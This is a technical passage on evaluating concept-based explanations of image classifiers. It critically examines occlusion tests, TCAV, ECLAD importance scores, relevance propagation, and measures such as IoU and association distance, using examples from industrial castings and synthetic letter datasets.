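$$\Delta_{\text{in}} = m(x) - m(x_{\text{region replaced}}), \qquad \Delta_{\text{out}} = m(x) - m(x_{\text{surroundings replaced}})$$

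The score must come from the same grid position each time, because taking the highest score anywhere on the map would hide the fact that a response had moved. For the engineer's casting, the region is the shiny patch, and the surroundings include the dark edge.

| Region replaced | Surroundings replaced | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Score falls | Score holds | The patch produces the response |
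| Score holds | Score falls | Something outside the patch produces it |
| Score falls | Score falls | The response needs both |
| Score holds | Score holds | Either is enough, or the replacement left the relevant pattern intact |

Testing the surroundings matters because concept vectors often respond to them. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained an ordinary detector for each of 148 concepts and collected 50 pictures in which it falsely detected the concept. They then trained a second detector to separate these mistakes from other pictures without the concept. Although none of its training pictures contained the concept, the second detector recognised it with an average accuracy of 74 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary detectors and 50 per cent for guessing. The two detectors' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. Much of what an ordinary detector learns is evidently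 context, such as the road under a car.

The replacement can itself cause a response. Zhang and Günther point out that black squares and noise add sharp edges, which a network may treat as features. On a casting, a black square could look like a large pinhole and raise the "defect" score. They also point out that networks can often still recognise what is in a blurred region.

*Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image-Neural Latent Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a gentler method, which blends a small, soft-edged spot of the picture into the local average brightness, measures how much the network's features change, and repeats this every two pixels. A 224-by-224-pixel picture would take 12,544 passes, so the method is better suited to examining a few pictures closely than to surveying thousands. The spots have a standard deviation of 4 pixels and would cover a pinhole but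 not a large dent.

Replacing a random region of the same size shows how much of the change comes from the disturbance alone. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) used this control, but measured classification accuracy rather than a concept's score. With pictures divided into a 16 by 16 grid, masking the regions marked as relevant to the task lowered accuracy more than random masking in all but one case. On a finer 56 by 56 grid, random masking sometimes lowered accuracy more, possibly because many small, scattered masks make a picture very unlike the training data. The researchers call these tests "not conclusive" and add that masking does not show where information travels inside the network.

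The best safeguard when testing a concept's response is to repeat the test with several replacements, such as plain metal copied from elsewhere on the part, the local average and a soft blend. If the score falls with the black square but not with copied metal, the square itself is the more likely cause of the drop.

### Tracing the response back to pixels

Gradient-based attribution methods can credit only pixels inside an activation's receptive field. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) proves a version of this for whole channels, showing that tracing a channel's activations back through the gradients marks only pixels that affect at least one active position. In the last stage of ResNet-18, most positions can depend on every pixel, so this restriction excludes almost no pixels.

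*CRAFT* (2023) finds concepts by cutting random crops out of pictures, enlarging them to full size and averaging their activations over the grid. Using crops avoids the uniform filling around ACE's patches. It then breaks the averaged activations down into a small set of concept vectors and a strength for each concept in each crop, with no negative numbers in either. For a new picture with averaged activations $a$, the strengths are the solution of

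$$u = \arg\min_{u \ge 0} \lVert a - Wu \rVert^2$$

where the columns of $W$ are the concept vectors. These strengths contain no positions because of the averaging, so CRAFT needs attribution to make a map. The difficulty is that an iterative solver computes $u$, and tracing gradients back through all its steps would be costly. CRAFT instead differentiates the conditions that the final solution has to satisfy, which gives the effect of each activation on each strength directly. Multiplying this by the effect of each pixel on the activations completes the chain from the concept to the picture.

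Suppose there are two channels and the concept vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1). A picture with activations (3, 1) then has concept strengths of 2 and 1. As long as both strengths stay positive, the first equals channel 1 minus channel 2. Pixels that raise channel 2 therefore count against the first concept, even though its vector has a zero for that channel. Adding or removing a concept can change the maps of the others.

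Concept relevance propagation starts from the network's output instead. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides up the output score layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. If unit $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$ to unit $j$, it receives the share

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contribute 3 and 1, it passes 6 to the first input and 2 to the second. To map a single concept, the method keeps only the relevance that passes through the chosen channel and sets the rest of that layer to zero. The map then shows the pixels through which the channel contributed to this output. A channel that responds strongly but has no effect on the output gets an empty map, so the method does not measure quite the same thing as an occlusion test of the concept's score.

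The shares can also become unstable. Contributions of 5 and −4 add up to 1, so a relevance of 1 would split into 5 and −4. Several variants of the rule limit this effect, and they produce different maps.

### Concepts that lie outside the object

In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues applied concept relevance propagation to four networks that outline objects or draw boxes around them. They treated each channel as a concept and gave it a context score, the share of its positive attribution that falls outside the object. For comparison, they also computed the score with several other attribution methods and from the channel's activation map, after resizing the object's outline or box to fit the map's grid.

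To check the scores, they replaced the backgrounds with noise, grey or random colours and measured how much each concept's relevance changed. Concepts with high context scores should be sensitive to this change. Scores from relevance propagation correlated with the measured sensitivity at 0.69, and scores from activation maps at 0.65. The typical error was 16 to 20 percentage points for relevance propagation and 36 to 48 for activation maps. Activation maps ranked the concepts almost as well but greatly overstated how much the concepts depended on the background.

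The activation maps were not necessarily in the wrong place. When a picture contained several giraffes, the channel for spotted skin responded to all of them, but the score counted every giraffe except the one in the box as background. The map correctly showed everything the network responded to, but it didn't show which giraffe mattered for this box. The comparison also somewhat favours relevance propagation, since the researchers used relevance both to choose the concepts and to measure their sensitivity.

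Attribution has more general weaknesses too. *CRAFT* notes that a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to the picture, that gradients in large vision networks are noisy, and that an attribution map can look convincing and still be wrong. A map that cleanly highlights the shiny patch is therefore a reason to replace the patch and see whether the score falls.

Dreyer and colleagues did this in one case, where attribution maps suggested that a detector relied on dogs to find frisbees. When they removed the dog from a picture and filled in the gap, the detector missed the frisbee. Setting the dog channels to zero inside the network lowered the frisbee score by only about 6 per cent in pictures with dogs, and had no significant effect in pictures without them. The second test does not change the pixels, so filling in the gap cannot explain its result. It supports the view that dogs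 have a real but modest influence on the frisbee score, and editing the picture may partly explain why the detector missed the frisbee in the first test.

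## Checking whether the model relies on the marked region

A network can respond strongly to something that has no effect on its answer. For example, the networks trained on ABplus learned to distinguish asterisks from plus signs, although only the letters A and B determine the class. A map of the asterisks can therefore be accurate without explaining any prediction. Checking whether the model relies on a marked region also requires measuring how the class score depends on that region.

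### What TCAV measures

Kim and colleagues' TCAV score is based on the sensitivity of the class score $z$ to a small step along the concept vector:

$$S(x) = \sum_{i,j,k} \frac{\partial z}{\partial A_{ijk}}\, w_{ijk}$$

The vector $w$ has length 1. Each gradient $\partial z / \partial A_{ijk}$ is the rate at which the class score rises with the activation $A_{ijk}$. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive.

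The TCAV score depends only on the sign of $S(x)$, so a concept can score 1 even if its effect is tiny. *Visual-TCAV* gives the example of golf balls, for which "grass" and "dimples" might have the same TCAV score although one contributes far more to the prediction. Suppose the sensitivities in four pictures are 5, 4, 6 and 5 for dimples and 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 for grass. Both concepts score 1. The accompanying statistical test compares the scores with 0.5, so it shows that the direction of the effect is consistent but not that the effect is large. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the size of the sensitivities instead. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) defines a version that averages $S(x)$ over the pictures that the network assigns to the class. It would give 5 for dimples and 0.125 for grass.

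TCAV also doesn't locate the concept, because $S(x)$ adds up the contributions from all positions. Contributions of 3 from the ball and −2 from the lawn give the same result as a contribution of 1 from anywhere. Nicolson and colleagues found that a flattened concept vector can favour one side of the picture, but the score still doesn't show which positions produced it. The picture's activations affect $S(x)$ only through the gradient. TCAV therefore measures whether more of the concept would raise the class score, which can be true even if the picture doesn't contain the concept.

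At the end of a ResNet or a DenseNet-121, the class score is a weighted sum of the averaged channels, so the gradient there is the same for every picture. $S(x)$ is then also the same for every picture, and because TCAV only counts signs, a single concept vector can only score 0 or 1. Averaging over 50 repetitions gives values in between, but these reflect how often the sign changes across repetitions and don't measure the size of the effect. When Posada-Moreno and colleagues compared ACE with ECLAD, they used this layer for ACE, which takes its importance scores from TCAV. Some of the misleading scores that they attribute to TCAV may therefore come from the choice of layer.

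### Gradient times activation over the mask

ECLAD's importance score uses both the size and the place of the effect. For each picture, the method computes the gradient of a class score with respect to the four chosen activation maps. It enlarges and joins these gradients in the same way as the activations, which gives every pixel a gradient vector $g$ alongside its descriptor $d$. The sensitivity of the pixel at row $a$ and column $b$ for class $c$ is their dot product:

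$$s^{c}_{x,(a,b)} = g^{c}_{x,(a,b)} \cdot d_{x,(a,b)}$$

At a single grid position, gradient times activation estimates how far the class score would fall if one set the activations there to zero.

The next step averages the sensitivity over all pixels in the mask of concept $j$, separately for pictures of class $c$ ($E_c$) and for all other pictures. The difference between the two averages is the contrastive sensitivity:

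$$\mathrm{CS}^{c}_{j} = \overline{S}^{\,c}_{j}(E_c) - \overline{S}^{\,c}_{j}(E \setminus E_c)$$

If a concept appears only in pictures of class $c$, nothing is left to subtract. Finally, ECLAD takes the class for which the concept's contrastive sensitivity is largest in absolute value, and divides by the largest absolute value for any concept and class:

$$\mathrm{RI}_j = \frac{\mathrm{CS}^{c_j}_{j}}{\max_{q,c} \left|\mathrm{CS}^{c}_{q}\right|}, \qquad c_j = \arg\max_c \left|\mathrm{CS}^{c}_{j}\right|$$

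This is the relative importance. Some made-up values for the class "defective" show how it behaves.

| Concept | Average in defective parts | Average in good parts | Contrastive sensitivity | Relative importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 0.8 | absent | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Inner edge | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Shiny patch | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The shiny patch scores zero even though it raises the "defective" score wherever it appears and could cause the network to reject good parts. Posada-Moreno and colleagues deliberately subtract the influence of any concept that pushes pictures of every class towards the same answer, because they regard such a concept as a bias rather than a distinguishing feature. The engineer needs to detect that influence, so she would do better to use the average sensitivity over the mask in her own picture, which the researchers suggest as a local measure of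 importance.

The scores are divided by the maximum, so some concept always scores 1.0, even in a network that has learned almost nothing. The score also measures influence per pixel, so a large region with weak influence at each pixel scores low even if its total contribution is large.

Gradients can also miss an activation's influence when the class score has levelled off. Suppose the class score equals an activation up to a maximum of 1, and the activation is 3. A small change in the activation has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero, and so is the gradient times the activation. Yet removing the activation would lower the score from 1 to 0. *Visual-TCAV* avoids this problem by using integrated gradients, which raises the activations from zero to their actual values in small steps, averages the gradients over those steps, and multiplies the average by the activation. In the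 example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the way and 0 afterwards, so the average is ⅓ and the result is ⅓ × 3 = 1.

To score a concept, *Visual-TCAV* multiplies the integrated gradients $G_{ijk}$ by the concept's channel weights and its map:

$$\sum_{i,j} \hat{M}_{ij} \sum_k \hat{w}_k\, G_{ijk}$$

The map $\hat{M}$ and the weights $\hat{w}$ range from 0 to 1, and the method keeps only positive values of $G$, so it can't show that a concept counted against a class. De Santis and colleagues report that the method's scores matched known answers better than TCAV's did in a controlled experiment.

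### Coarse layers count for more

ECLAD adds the sensitivities from four layers without weighting them. This gives the coarse layers much more influence on the sum, according to a calculation from the formula rather than a published finding.

Consider a ReLU network, which sets negative values to zero, and assume that it has no bias terms, the constants that layers usually add to their sums. Multiplying all the activations of one layer by $t$ then multiplies the class score by $t$ as well. Differentiating $z(tA) = t\,z(A)$ with respect to $t$ and setting $t$ to 1 gives

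$$\sum_{i,j,k} \frac{\partial z}{\partial A_{ijk}}\, A_{ijk} = z$$

The sum of gradient times activation thus equals the class score at every layer that all the information passes through. A 7 by 7 layer divides this total among 49 positions, and a 56 by 56 layer among 3,136.

With nearest-neighbour upsampling from a grid with $H$ positions per side, each value goes to $(224/H)^2$ pixels, so the average over all pixels is

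$$\frac{1}{224^2} \left(\frac{224}{H}\right)^2 z = \frac{z}{H^2}$$

| Stage of ResNet-18 | Grid | Average over all pixels | Weight relative to stage 1 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | z / 3,136 | 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 28 × 28 | z / 784 | 4 | 5% |
| 3 | 14 × 14 | z / 196 | 16 | 19% |
| 4 | 7 × 7 | z / 49 | 64 | 75% |

The 7 by 7 layer has 64 times the weight of the 56 by 56 layer in the importance score. Most of the score comes from blocks 32 pixels wide, although early layers may give the mask a sharp border. A strip of background beside a scratch can therefore receive much of the scratch's sensitivity.

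The factor of 64 is only a guide for real networks. Bias terms break the exact equality between layers, and ECLAD's bilinear interpolation blends activations and gradients separately before multiplying them. The shares inside a mask can also differ from those for the whole image.

The imbalance is different in DenseNet-121, where the last layer on Posada-Moreno and colleagues' list supplies only 32 of the 1,024 channels that the network averages at the end. Only part of the class score therefore passes through that layer. If that part were 1/32, the four weights would be 1, 4, 16 and 2, and the 14 by 14 layer, with a weight of 16, would account for 70 per cent of the total.

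A simple correction is to multiply each layer's sensitivities by its number of grid positions before adding them. Each layer's average over all pixels is then $z$. For networks with bias terms, one can use integrated gradients, which at any layer add up to the class score minus the score the network gives when all of that layer's activations are zero. The score with zeroed activations can still vary between layers, so the totals may differ.

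### The cheaper score

In their industrial follow-up, Posada-Moreno and colleagues first reduce the list of class scores $y$ to a single number, so that one gradient per picture is enough:

$$D(y) = \lVert y\mathbf{1}^\top - \mathbf{1}y^\top \rVert_2$$

The expression inside the bars is a table of differences between every pair of class scores. For scores of 3, 1 and 0, the differences are 2, 3 and 1, and each appears twice with opposite signs. If the norm is the square root of the sum of squares, $D$ is √28, or about 5.3. A larger value means the network separates the classes more clearly.

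The method then computes the gradient of $D$ with respect to the pixels, adds up its absolute values inside the concept's mask, and averages over the $n_j$ pictures that contain the concept:

$$\bar{r}_j = \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_x \left\lVert \nabla_x D(f(x)) \odot m^{j}_{x} \right\rVert_1, \qquad I_j = \frac{\bar{r}_j}{\max_q \bar{r}_q}$$

This score avoids the layer imbalance because the gradient goes all the way back to the pixels. But it does not show which class a concept supports, or whether the concept raises or lowers a class's score. It also favours large regions, because it sums over pixels instead of averaging. If a scratch covers 100 pixels with a gradient of 10 each, and the background covers 40,000 pixels with a gradient of 0.1 each, the scratch scores 1,000 and the background 4,000. Averaging would put the scratch ahead by a factor of 100.

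### Scores for retinas, castings and industrial materials

Posada-Moreno and colleagues applied the original score to retinas and castings, and the one that takes less computation to three industrial tasks. All five networks were DenseNet-121s. The two kinds of score are not comparable.

| Task | Highest-scoring concepts | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Retinas | Micro-aneurysms 1.0, hard exudates 0.8, thin vessels 0.7 | Other blood vessels 0.57 |
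| Metal castings | Defects 1.0, well-formed inner edges 0.49 | Background 0.0 |
| Glass-fibre textiles | Punctures, broken threads, missing bindings, bindings 11 mm apart, bindings 22 mm apart | Below 0.01 |
| Carbon-fibre textiles | Folds in two directions, gaps 0.14 | Below 0.03 |
| Solar modules | Missing panels, broken panels, foreign objects 0.28 | Below 0.04 |

Three of the six glass-fibre classes differed in how threads bound a carbon fibre to the fabric. The network had separate concepts for the two spacings and for missing bindings, although all three classes contain the same kind of thread. The carbon-fibre network distinguished folds, gaps and normal fabric. For the solar modules, the researchers used 5,000 pictures that imitate a drone inspection of a power plant.

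People judged by eye how well these concepts match what specialists look for. The researchers did this themselves for the retinas and castings. In the industrial study, a human expert looked at example pictures, and in the carbon-fibre case the expert also saw the importance scores. An expert who sees a blurry patch labelled as the most important concept may be more inclined to recognise a fold in it. Hiding the scores and asking several experts to name the concepts independently would be easy improvements.

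The low score for gaps shows that the scores are hard to interpret. Gaps were one of the three classes, and the network classified every test picture correctly, so it must have had a reliable way to recognise them. If it used the gaps themselves, a score of 0.14 badly understates their importance. The score that needs less computation would understate it because gaps are small dark spots where threads cross, and they cover far fewer pixels than folds.

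The researchers also draw a conclusion about folds that the scores don't support. Because the network's accuracy was perfect, they wondered whether it was using something simpler, such as average brightness. They report using the concepts to verify that the centre of the fold mattered and the intensity of the region did not. But a high score for the pixels in a fold shows only that changing those pixels would affect the output. The network could be responding to their brightness, to the bend in the threads or to both.

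The network's errors add a little more evidence for the TCAV results on retinal images. Kim and colleagues found that aneurysms typical of a higher grade of retinopathy had a fairly high TCAV score for grade 1. The network also often misclassified grade 1 as grade 2, as one would expect if it gave these aneurysms too much weight. Other features could cause the same confusion, so the comparison is only a consistency check.

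### Does a background score of zero rule out bias?

The casting network's background score of 0.0 doesn't show that the background is free of biases, though Posada-Moreno and colleagues draw that conclusion. One reason is that their score, contrastive sensitivity, subtracts any influence that is the same in every class, which is what they call a bias. A background that pushed all castings equally towards "defective" would score zero.

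Averaging sensitivity over pixels can also hide a small cue. If a factory marked defective parts with a sticker covering 200 pixels, and the sticker fell within a background concept of 20,000 pixels, averaging over the whole concept would shrink the sticker's sensitivity to a hundredth.

The most serious problem is that information from the background can reach the prediction through positions on the object. Receptive fields in deep layers are wide enough for this. Suppose one channel responds to metal that has a bright background nearby:

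$$A = \max(0,\; \text{metal here} + \text{bright background nearby} - 1)$$

Both terms are either 0 or 1. Suppose too that the "defective" score is the sum of this channel over all positions.

| Position | Bright background | Dark background |
|---|---|---|
| On the metal | 1 | 0 |
| On the background | 0 | 0 |

The network classifies the part as defective or not based entirely on the background's brightness. But the activation at background positions is always zero, so gradient times activation is also zero there, and all the measured sensitivity falls on the metal. An importance map would show a bright object on a dark background, wrongly suggesting that the network relies on the object.

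An earlier layer could reveal the problem. If it has a channel for bright background, that channel is active at background positions and has a positive gradient when metal is nearby. But judging by the layer calculation, an early layer on a fine grid probably has little weight in ECLAD's average, so the score could still be close to zero. The score that takes less compute would be more likely to detect this influence because it uses gradients at the pixels. In the example, making a bright background slightly darker lowers the channel's response, so the background pixels have a nonzero gradient.

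The casting network may well ignore the background, since the photographs are fairly uniform and defects are a plausible basis for its decisions. A score of zero is another reason to expect this, but testing it requires changing the background to see whether the network's output changes.

### Changing the region and measuring the prediction

The occlusion tests used to check concept maps measure whether a concept's score changes at a given position. Here, the test measures changes in the class score or the predicted label instead. For the castings, one could cut out each part and place it on a background from another photograph, using all four combinations of part and background. The table gives invented values for the "defective" score minus the "good" score, so positive values mean that the network rejects the part.

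| | Background from a good part's photo | Background from a defective part's photo |
|---|---|---|
| Good part | −4 | −1 |
| Defective part | 3 | 6 |

In this example, changing the part raises the value by 7 and changing the background raises it by 3. The background's effect is too small to change any of the four labels, but it could change the label of a part with a value of −2. Unlike relative importance, these differences do not depend on the other concepts' scores. Over many pictures, one can also count how many labels change.

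Cutting and pasting leaves seams that might affect the network. As a control, one can swap backgrounds between photographs of the same class, which creates the same kind of seams. If those swaps change the values as much as swaps between classes do, the editing probably caused the change.

Replacing the background pixels tests every route from the background to the prediction, including those through positions on the object. Editing the activations instead helps to separate these routes. In the metal channel example, replacing the background pixels changes the prediction, but setting the deep activations at background positions to zero does not. Together, these results show that the network uses the background, but that the information has moved to other positions by that layer.

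Kim and colleagues' experiment with captions shows how an intervention can test an importance score such as TCAV's. For cabs, accuracy without captions stayed high, and TCAV gave the object a high score in every network. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions was higher in networks trained with less reliable captions, and TCAV's score for the object rose with that accuracy. This supports TCAV in a case with two clearly separate concepts, but it is weaker evidence for concepts that overlap or always occur together.

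Interventions can also separate properties that share the same pixels, which no mask can do. To test whether the carbon-fibre network uses a fold's shape or its brightness, one could brighten or darken the fold without moving the threads and see whether the label changes. The engineer can test her casting by replacing either the shiny patch or the dark edge with plain metal copied from elsewhere. If the network accepts the part only when she replaces the shiny patch, she should collect more pictures of good parts with shiny patches.

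## Scoring concept maps against known regions

Replacing the shiny patch on a casting tests only one map of one picture. To compare methods, researchers have to score thousands of masks automatically, so they use pictures in which they already know what every pixel shows. A mask can be too large, too small or in the wrong place, and the common measures treat these errors very differently.

### Overlap, peaks and distances

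Suppose a picture is a single row of ten pixels and the object covers pixels 4 and 5. IoU compares the mask $M$ with the true region $R$:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap R|}{|M \cup R|}$$

A mask on pixels 5 and 6 shares one pixel with the object, and together they cover three, so the IoU is 1/3. A mask on pixels 7 and 8 and another on pixels 9 and 10 both score 0, even though the first is closer to the object.

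Recall is the shared area divided by the area of the region, and precision is the shared area divided by the area of the mask. Holzapfel and colleagues use a form of precision, called relevance mass accuracy, that works on graded maps without a cut-off. It is the share of the map's total positive score that falls inside the region. A map with a score of 3 at pixel 5 and 1 at pixel 6 gets 3/4 if only pixel 5 is in the region. They chose this measure partly because a network may use only part of an object, and a map of that part shouldn't score lower for leaving out the rest.

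The pointing game uses only the location of the highest score in the map. A picture counts as a hit if this peak falls inside the region, wherever the other high scores lie, and the result is the share of pictures that are hits. ECLAD's masks contain only ones and zeros, so they have no single peak, though one could use the pixel whose descriptor is closest to the cluster centre.

*HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) also uses the name "pointing game", but in a different sense. It trains linear classifiers on activations to locate concepts such as "bird" and "animal", and its "pointing game" score is the mask's recall. It also reports localization accuracy, the share of pictures in which a box around the located region has an IoU above 0.5 with the box around the object. Boxes are more forgiving than masks because two specks at opposite corners of an object can have the same box as the object.

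Posada-Moreno and colleagues score masks by an association distance. For every pixel of the region, they measure the distance to the nearest pixel of the mask. They do the same from the mask to the region and add everything up:

$$D(R, M) = \sum_{p \in R} \min_{q \in M} \lVert p - q \rVert + \sum_{q \in M} \min_{p \in R} \lVert q - p \rVert$$

A perfect mask has a distance of 0. For the mask on pixels 7–8, the object's two pixels are 3 and 2 away from the mask, and the mask's two pixels are 2 and 3 away from the object, so the distances add up to 10.

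| Mask | IoU | Recall | Precision | Association distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels 5–6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Pixels 7–8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Pixels 9–10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Pixel 5 only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| All ten pixels | 1/5 | 1 | 1/5 | 21 |

Marking all ten pixels gives a better IoU than marking 7–8, but the worst distance in the table. Precision does not penalise a network for using only part of the object, but this also means that a mask covering half the object gets a perfect score.

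### Large objects have large distances

Doubling a picture's height and width multiplies the number of pixels in a mask by four and every distance by two. The association distance therefore becomes about eight times as large, even though the mask is no worse and its IoU stays the same. Association distances are thus comparable only between pictures of the same size.

Objects of different sizes in one picture cause the same difficulty. The table compares a pinhole 10 pixels square with an object 100 pixels square. The last column shows the average distance in pixels, which is the association distance divided by the total number of pixels in the region and the mask.

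| Object | Mask | IoU | Association distance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 3 pixels too wide on every side | 0.39 | 346 | 1.0 |
| 100 × 100 | 3 pixels too wide on every side | 0.89 | 2,506 | 0.1 |
| 10 × 10 | Right size, 10 pixels too far right | 0 | 1,100 | 5.5 |

The mask in the last row misses the pinhole completely, yet its association distance is less than half that of the nearly perfect mask on the large object. The average distance ranks the three masks sensibly and only doubles when the picture doubles in size, but Posada-Moreno and colleagues use the plain sum instead.

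The formula is also undefined when one of the masks is empty, because there is no nearest pixel to measure to. This happens often, since a letter that defines one class is missing from every picture of the other. Skipping those pictures would let a concept mark the letter in one class and random background in the other with no penalty for the background. Anyone reusing the measure should state how they handle empty masks.

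### Masks beside the object

Posada-Moreno and colleagues designed the distance for concepts that lie next to an object. Using ECLAD, they found one in a ResNet-18 trained to tell the letter C from the letter O. The concept covered the gap on the right of the C, where an O has its closing stroke. The gap is a valid cue for recognising a C, but a mask of it shares no pixels with the letter, so its IoU is 0.

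They compared their measure with IoU and with two measures from cluster analysis, normalised mutual information and the adjusted Rand score. Normalised mutual information measures how much a pixel's group in one mask reveals about its group in the other. The adjusted Rand score counts the pairs of pixels that are in the same group in both masks or in different groups in both, and corrects for chance agreement.

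In one test, two identical masks of a letter started in the same place and one moved away from the other. The three alternative measures fell as the overlap shrank, then stopped changing once the letters no longer overlapped, at an offset of about 70 pixels. The association distance kept rising. With the letter O, the alternatives improved again at about 40 pixels, where a vertical stroke of one O slid over a stroke of the other. In a second test, the other mask was a shape that surrounded the letter and moved outwards in steps. Again, only the association distance rose steadily.

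The two clustering measures are also a poor choice because both treat a mask as a division of the pixels into two groups and ignore which group is the object. A mask of everything except the letter would therefore get the top score of 1.

These tests show that the distance behaves as its designers intended, but not that near misses deserve credit. A mask of the gap in a C and a mask that sits just off a pinhole can have similar distances, although the first may accurately show what the network uses and the second is misplaced. IoU is the better measure when the goal is to outline pinholes, but the distance is more useful for matching unnamed concepts to the nearest known object, which is how the ECLAD study uses it.

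### Letters with known pixels

*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which introduced ConceptShap, had already scored concepts on generated images with known concepts. The researchers extracted five concepts with each of several methods, including ACE and k-means clustering. They asked people to identify each concept from its closest examples and computed an automatic alignment score. People agreed with one another on more of ConceptShap's concepts than on those of any other method. Posada-Moreno and colleagues object to tests that use only whole-picture labels, because a concept can match the label while responding to something else in the picture.

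They therefore built six collections of pictures from separate parts, which they call primitives, and kept a mask of each part's exact pixels. Each collection has two classes of 200 pictures each, all 224 by 224 pixels.

| Collection | What separates the classes | What is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| AB | A cork-textured A or a green B | A cotton-textured plus sign, an orange-peel background |
| ABplus | A foil-textured A or a green B | Several solid-coloured symbols, a sponge background |
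| Big-Small | A blue B, 100 or 40 pixels high | A cotton-textured plus sign, a cork background |
| CO | A foil-textured C or O | A cotton-textured plus sign, a cork background |
| colorGB | A letter (A or B) in blue or green | A green C or D in some pictures, a plus sign, an orange-peel background |
| isA | A blue A or another blue letter from B to H | A grey background |

The irrelevant parts are balanced between the classes. The researchers expanded these collections with two subsets of MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of products and materials with their defects outlined. One subset shows leather.

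They trained five kinds of CNN (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0 and VGG16) on each of eight datasets, using 20 random seeds each time, which gave 800 networks. They then applied ECLAD, ACE and ConceptShap to every network, for a total of 2,400 extractions. Repeating the training matters a great deal. In a sensitivity analysis of their time-series method, Holzapfel and colleagues found that the random seed explained 70 per cent of the variance in how well concepts matched the known patterns, while the number of small clusters explained 2 per cent.

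### Representation and importance correctness

The validation matches each extracted concept to the primitive with the smallest association distance. A concept is "aligned" if that primitive helps determine the class and the distance is below a cut-off. All other concepts are "unaligned", including accurate masks of the plus sign, which does not determine the class.

Representation correctness measures location. It is the average distance of the aligned concepts $C_a$ from their primitives, with a minus sign so that higher is better:

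$$\mathrm{RC} = -\frac{1}{|C_a|} \sum_{j \in C_a} D_j$$

The best possible value is 0. Importance correctness compares the importance scores $I_j$ of the aligned concepts with those of the unaligned concepts $C_u$:

$$\mathrm{IC} = \frac{1}{\max_j |I_j|} \left( \frac{1}{|C_a|} \sum_{j \in C_a} |I_j| - \frac{1}{|C_u|} \sum_{j \in C_u} |I_j| \right)$$

If two aligned concepts have importance scores of 1.0 and 0.6, and three unaligned ones have 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the result is the difference between the two groups' means, 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. A value of 1 means every aligned concept has the maximum importance and every other concept has none.

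Each method has its own importance scores. ECLAD uses its relative importance score, and ConceptShap uses Shapley values, which estimate a concept's average contribution to accuracy. ACE's TCAV scores run from 0 to 1 with 0.5 as the neutral value, so the researchers doubled them and subtracted 1.

### Similar locations, better importance scores

ECLAD's representation correctness was comparable to ACE's and consistently better than ConceptShap's. ACE did better where objects have clear boundaries, as in the leather photographs and the green B. ECLAD did better on less clearly defined features, such as the textured A and the stroke that closes an O.

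ECLAD's clearer gain was in importance correctness. Posada-Moreno and colleagues say in one place that its importance scores beat the other methods' in all experiments, but in another that its importance correctness was higher for most combinations of collection and network. The second, weaker claim is safer to rely on. The aggregated plots cover three of the eight collections (AB, CO and leather), which the researchers describe as representative.

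The results for a single ResNet-34 trained on AB illustrate these averages. ECLAD found separate concepts for the A, the B and the plus sign. ACE found the B and the plus sign but not the A, and several of its concepts were patches of the same background. ConceptShap found two concepts for the B and none for the A or the plus sign. ECLAD gave low importance to the plus sign and the other unaligned concepts, while ACE and ConceptShap each gave high importance to some unaligned concepts.

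ACE may have been at a disadvantage here because, in the ResNets and DenseNet-121, a single TCAV score at the chosen layer can only be 0 or 1, and after rescaling, both values count as maximum importance. Applying ECLAD's importance score to ACE's masks would show how much of the gain comes from the score and how much from the concepts.

### When a faithful method loses marks

The validation assumes that the network learned the features its designers intended. Posada-Moreno and colleagues acknowledge this and chose simple pictures to make the assumption more likely to hold. But a network can solve AB by detecting only the B and outputting "A" whenever the B is missing. A method that describes this network faithfully might give the B an importance of 1 and everything else 0. With one concept for each letter, its importance correctness would be 0.5, because both letters count as important primitives.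 A method that wrongly gave the A an importance of 1 as well would score a perfect 1.

This may have happened in the ResNet-34 example. The researchers single out two concepts as important, including the one for the B but not the one for the A. Erasing the A from the pictures would show whether the network uses it. High accuracy doesn't show this, since both strategies achieve it.

Holzapfel and colleagues acknowledge the same assumption. They limited one of their synthetic datasets to a single channel because a CNN trained on several channels would probably have learned a different cue than the intended one. They add that networks' behaviour is not entirely predictable even on simpler datasets.

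### Missing concepts cost nothing

Representation correctness averages only over concepts that are already close to an important primitive. Suppose one method finds the A at a distance of 2,000 and the B at a distance of 1,000, while another finds only the B, at 800. The first scores −1,500 and the second −800, so the method that missed a letter scores higher. A concept beyond the cut-off distance also no longer lowers the score. ACE's failure to find the A in the ResNet-34 example therefore could not lower its representation correctness for that network, which makes the description "comparable with ACE" hard to interpret.

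The sum of distances is also biased against larger regions. In Big-Small, the larger B is 2.5 times as tall as the smaller one, so a mask with the same relative error has a summed distance about 16 times as large (2.5³). A fixed cut-off is therefore much stricter for the large letter.

Holzapfel and colleagues replaced the measure in their time-series work. For each known pattern, they take the concept that matches it best and average over the patterns, which for signals with one channel gives

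$$\mathrm{sRC} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{p} \max_k A_{pk}$$

Here $A_{pk}$ is the average relevance mass accuracy of concept $k$ for pattern $p$, and $n$ is the number of patterns. A method that misses a pattern now gets a lower score, and there is no cut-off for which concepts count. The absence of each shape is also treated as a pattern, because a network can learn that a square is absent as easily as it can learn that one is present.

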